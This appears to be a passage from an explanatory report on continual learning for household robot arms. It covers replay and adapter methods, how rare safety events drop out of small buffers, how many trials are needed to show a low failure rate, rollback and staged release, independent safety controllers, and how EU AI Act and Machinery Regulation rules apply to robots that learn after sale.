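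XIA still needs the replay buffer. Without stored frames, it raised QwenVLA's success on LIBERO-Goal only from 8.8% to 21.6%. Ordinary replay with a larger buffer provides much of the same benefit. In the same training run, it reached 69.2% with 500 frames per task, compared with about 73% for XIA with 100 frames and 83.0% for XIA with 500. Each update also took about 70% longer with XIA.

On a real arm, the robot learned to put an orange on a cutting board, move slices of starfruit to a plate, and put an orange in a bowl. These are its successes in 20 attempts at each task after all three:

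| Task | Replay | Replay with XIA |
|---|---|---|
| Orange on the cutting board | 4 | 19 |
| Starfruit on the plate | 12 | 16 |
| Orange in the bowl | 20 | 20 |

With ordinary replay, the robot moved the orange towards the bowl in 12 of its 20 attempts at the first task. XIA corrected most of these errors, but its results in a simulated kitchen were weaker. Average success there rose from 23.6% to 32.0%, though performance fell slightly on two of the five tasks.

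Chen and colleagues point out that the teacher's responses may be wrong. Like other forms of distillation, XIA can therefore preserve outdated behaviour.

Testers can detect a takeover by recording which goal the robot reached under each instruction. For example, after OpenVLA-OFT learned a ten-task LIBERO sequence with ordinary replay, it completed the ninth task in 20 of 50 attempts when told to do the second. With these records, a household could avoid the instruction that has become dangerous.

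### Rare events disappear from small buffers

Some of the most important safety lessons happen only once. Suppose that in one of 500 dishwasher demonstrations, a toddler reaches into the machine and the person steering the robot stops the arm. If the program keeps 20 of the 500 episodes at random, each has the same chance of staying:

$$P(\text{near-miss stays}) = \frac{20}{500} = 4\%$$

With Zhu and colleagues' equal quotas, the buffer holds 20 episodes per task after five tasks and 10 after ten, when the chance that it includes a given demonstration falls to 2%. Even if five of a task's demonstrations each included a near-miss, there would be an 81% chance that none of them was among the 20 episodes held after five tasks.

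The program is more likely to keep part of a near-miss if it stores scattered frames instead of whole episodes. Twenty half-minute episodes at 30 frames a second contain 18,000 frames. If the program picked that many frames at random from all 500 episodes, it would have a 91% chance of keeping at least one frame from a two-second near-miss. But on average it would keep only 2.4 of the near-miss's 60 frames, too few to have much influence on training.

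Rehearsal-free methods have the same weakness. EWC averages a weight's importance over the old data, so one demonstration in 500 normally contributes about 0.2% of the total.

The simplest fix is to mark safety-critical events and reserve space for them in the replay buffer. Coursey and colleagues suggest using replay buffers to rehearse such situations, but they didn't test this. Somebody would also have to choose where each recording starts, so that the robot trains on the stop and not on the movement that nearly caused an accident.

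Anyone who can alter the buffer can also change what the robot learns, so the recordings need protection from corruption and tampering.

### What to test again after an update

When a robot trains on the coffee machine with replay, the update can change any trainable weight and therefore any behaviour. Replay makes damage to the dishwasher skill less likely, but only a test can show that the skill still works. The same is true of EWC, distillation and a LoRA update merged into the model. A robot that has learned forty tasks would need forty tests of old skills each time it learned a new one.

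Frozen adapters make it easier to find which of a robot's responses may have changed. In CLARE, the old weights stay fixed, so adding the coffee machine's discriminator can change a layer's choice of adapter only if the new discriminator has the smallest error. Otherwise, the layer works exactly as before. If the new discriminator doesn't have the smallest error in any layer for a given scene, the robot's response to that scene can't have changed.

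A manufacturer could check this without moving the robot by running a set of dishwasher images through the updated network and counting how often the coffee machine's discriminator is selected. If it is never selected, those scenes need no new physical test. Otherwise, the scenes where it is selected are the ones to test first.

This check needs images of old tasks, which an exemplar-free robot has deleted. The manufacturer could instead record a separate test set in its laboratory. This avoids keeping recordings from people's homes, but the test set might miss what is unusual about a particular kitchen. Römer and colleagues also suggest training the discriminators on any available failed demonstrations to make routing more robust.

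The check doesn't cover the new skill. Even when the base model is frozen, a new adapter can still produce a fast or forceful movement, so the coffee machine task needs its own safety tests.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Most robot experiments in this field use ten or twenty attempts per task. This is enough to detect catastrophic forgetting but not to show that a robot is safe. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

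$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten could therefore still fail about one time in four. The 20 perfect attempts with the orange and the bowl are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. When there are more attempts, dividing three by their number gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

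Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails at a task less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, or 473 if one attempt fails. At two minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, 300 attempts take ten hours. Showing this for ten tasks at once, with the same overall confidence, takes about 528 perfect attempts at each task, or more than a week of continuous testing. A robot that learned something new every night would change before the ten-task test was finished, and results from the old version don't automatically apply to the new one.

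Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a robot that does a task once a day would fail three or four times a year. That is acceptable if the robot leaves a cup on the counter, but not if it hits someone. Testers should therefore count breaches of a safety limit separately from failed tasks. They should also record the highest force and speed in each attempt, since a rise in force from 40 to 90 newtons can reveal a problem before the robot exceeds a limit of 100.

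The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Three hundred attempts in one tidy kitchen provide little evidence of how the robot will behave in a kitchen with a dog. Testers can't put a real toddler near the arm, so they need dummies or simulation for the most important cases.

### Limiting the damage from a bad update

Since tests can't find every fault, a manufacturer also needs a way to undo an update, a way to release it gradually, and limits that keep working when the policy is wrong.

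A rollback switches the robot back to its previous version. The program has to restore everything the old policy used, including the range of its movements and the router's discriminators. If a faulty recording caused the problem, someone also has to remove it from the buffer, or the next training run may teach the same fault again. A rollback could also bring back outdated behaviour, such as putting the cleaning fluid in the cupboard under the sink, or restore a version trained on recordings that a person has since had erased.

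In a staged release, a few robots receive the update first. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 tasks. By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each robot does ten tasks a day, this takes 150 days with 20 robots and three days with 1,000. Starting with a small group exposes fewer people to the fault, but the manufacturer takes much longer to find it.

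A staged release across homes works when every robot gets the same update. A robot that has learned overnight from its own household's demonstrations has a policy that no one has tested in any other home. That policy can still be introduced in stages. It could first choose actions for recorded scenes without moving the arm, then move the arm slowly while someone watches, and only later run at normal speed.

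The most direct way to keep a robot from forgetting its safety limits is to enforce them in a separate controller. This controller checks every command from the policy, caps the arm's speed and force, and stops the arm when a person comes too close. Training never changes the controller, so the robot can't forget these limits.

The distance at which the arm should stop depends on its speed. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_p$ while the arm moves towards them at $v_r$. If the controller takes $t_r$ seconds to react and the arm takes $t_b$ seconds to brake evenly, the distance needed is at least

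$$S = v_p(t_r+t_b) + v_r t_r + \tfrac12 v_r t_b$$

If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 0.5 metres a second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.3 seconds, $S$ is 0.77 metres. If the robot learns to move its arm twice as fast and the brakes are no stronger, braking takes 0.6 seconds and $S$ rises to 1.52 metres. The distance that was safe before the update would then be about half what is needed, unless the controller capped the arm's speed.

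Such a controller can't detect whether the robot is doing the right task. The robot can put the orange in the wrong place, or cleaning fluid within a toddler's reach, without exceeding a speed limit. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is pouring boiling water.

### What the rules require

The EU has the most specific rules on machines that learn after sale, but amendments in 2026 changed how they apply to robots.

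The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before a company sells a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the current user keeps the system. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. In the text that activeMind.legal reproduces, changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and the technical documentation describes them.

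A manufacturer could specify in advance that a robot will learn only by adding new adapters, never exceed a fixed speed, and pass certain tests before it uses a new skill. Such limits would be harder to define for replay training that can change every weight.

However, this exception no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its text on EUR-Lex moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's articles apply, not including Article 43. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what those requirements must reflect, including the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. That list doesn't include Article 43 either, so it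 is unclear whether robots will get an equivalent rule on predetermined changes.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act's direct high-risk rules no longer cover machinery |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

Unions and other critics have objected to the gap before 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI-specific rules for safety functions in the meantime. But the same amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products until 2 August 2028, so the move to the Machinery Regulation adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery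 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full, and that manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until machinery standards for AI exist.

The Machinery Regulation already has some rules on learning. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the certification company Nemko, describes a related category for machines with such systems built in. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules if they could lead to danger, including changes made while the machine is learning. Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

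These categories depend on whether the learned part performs a safety function. A neural network that detects people and stops the arm clearly does, but a policy that only chooses movements may not if a conventional controller enforces the limits. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the limits outside the policy. The AI Act's definition of a safety component is broader. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the definition excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation, but includes AI whose failure could endanger people. A household robot's policy provides convenience, but its failure could also injure someone.

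Machinery law also has its own definition of substantial modification, covering digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that make the machine less safe. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Learning planned by the manufacturer may therefore fall outside the definition, much as it does under the AI Act. A robot that learned an unplanned task with new dangers, such as using a kitchen knife, would be harder to classify.

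A home robot may not count as machinery, because the Machinery Regulation excludes some household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. In that case, the AI Act could still apply to it directly.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation and use. It covers functions such as protective stops, speed limits and limits on contact with people, which have to work reliably whatever program directs the arm. Companies can use the standard to design the independent controller for an industrial robot. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.
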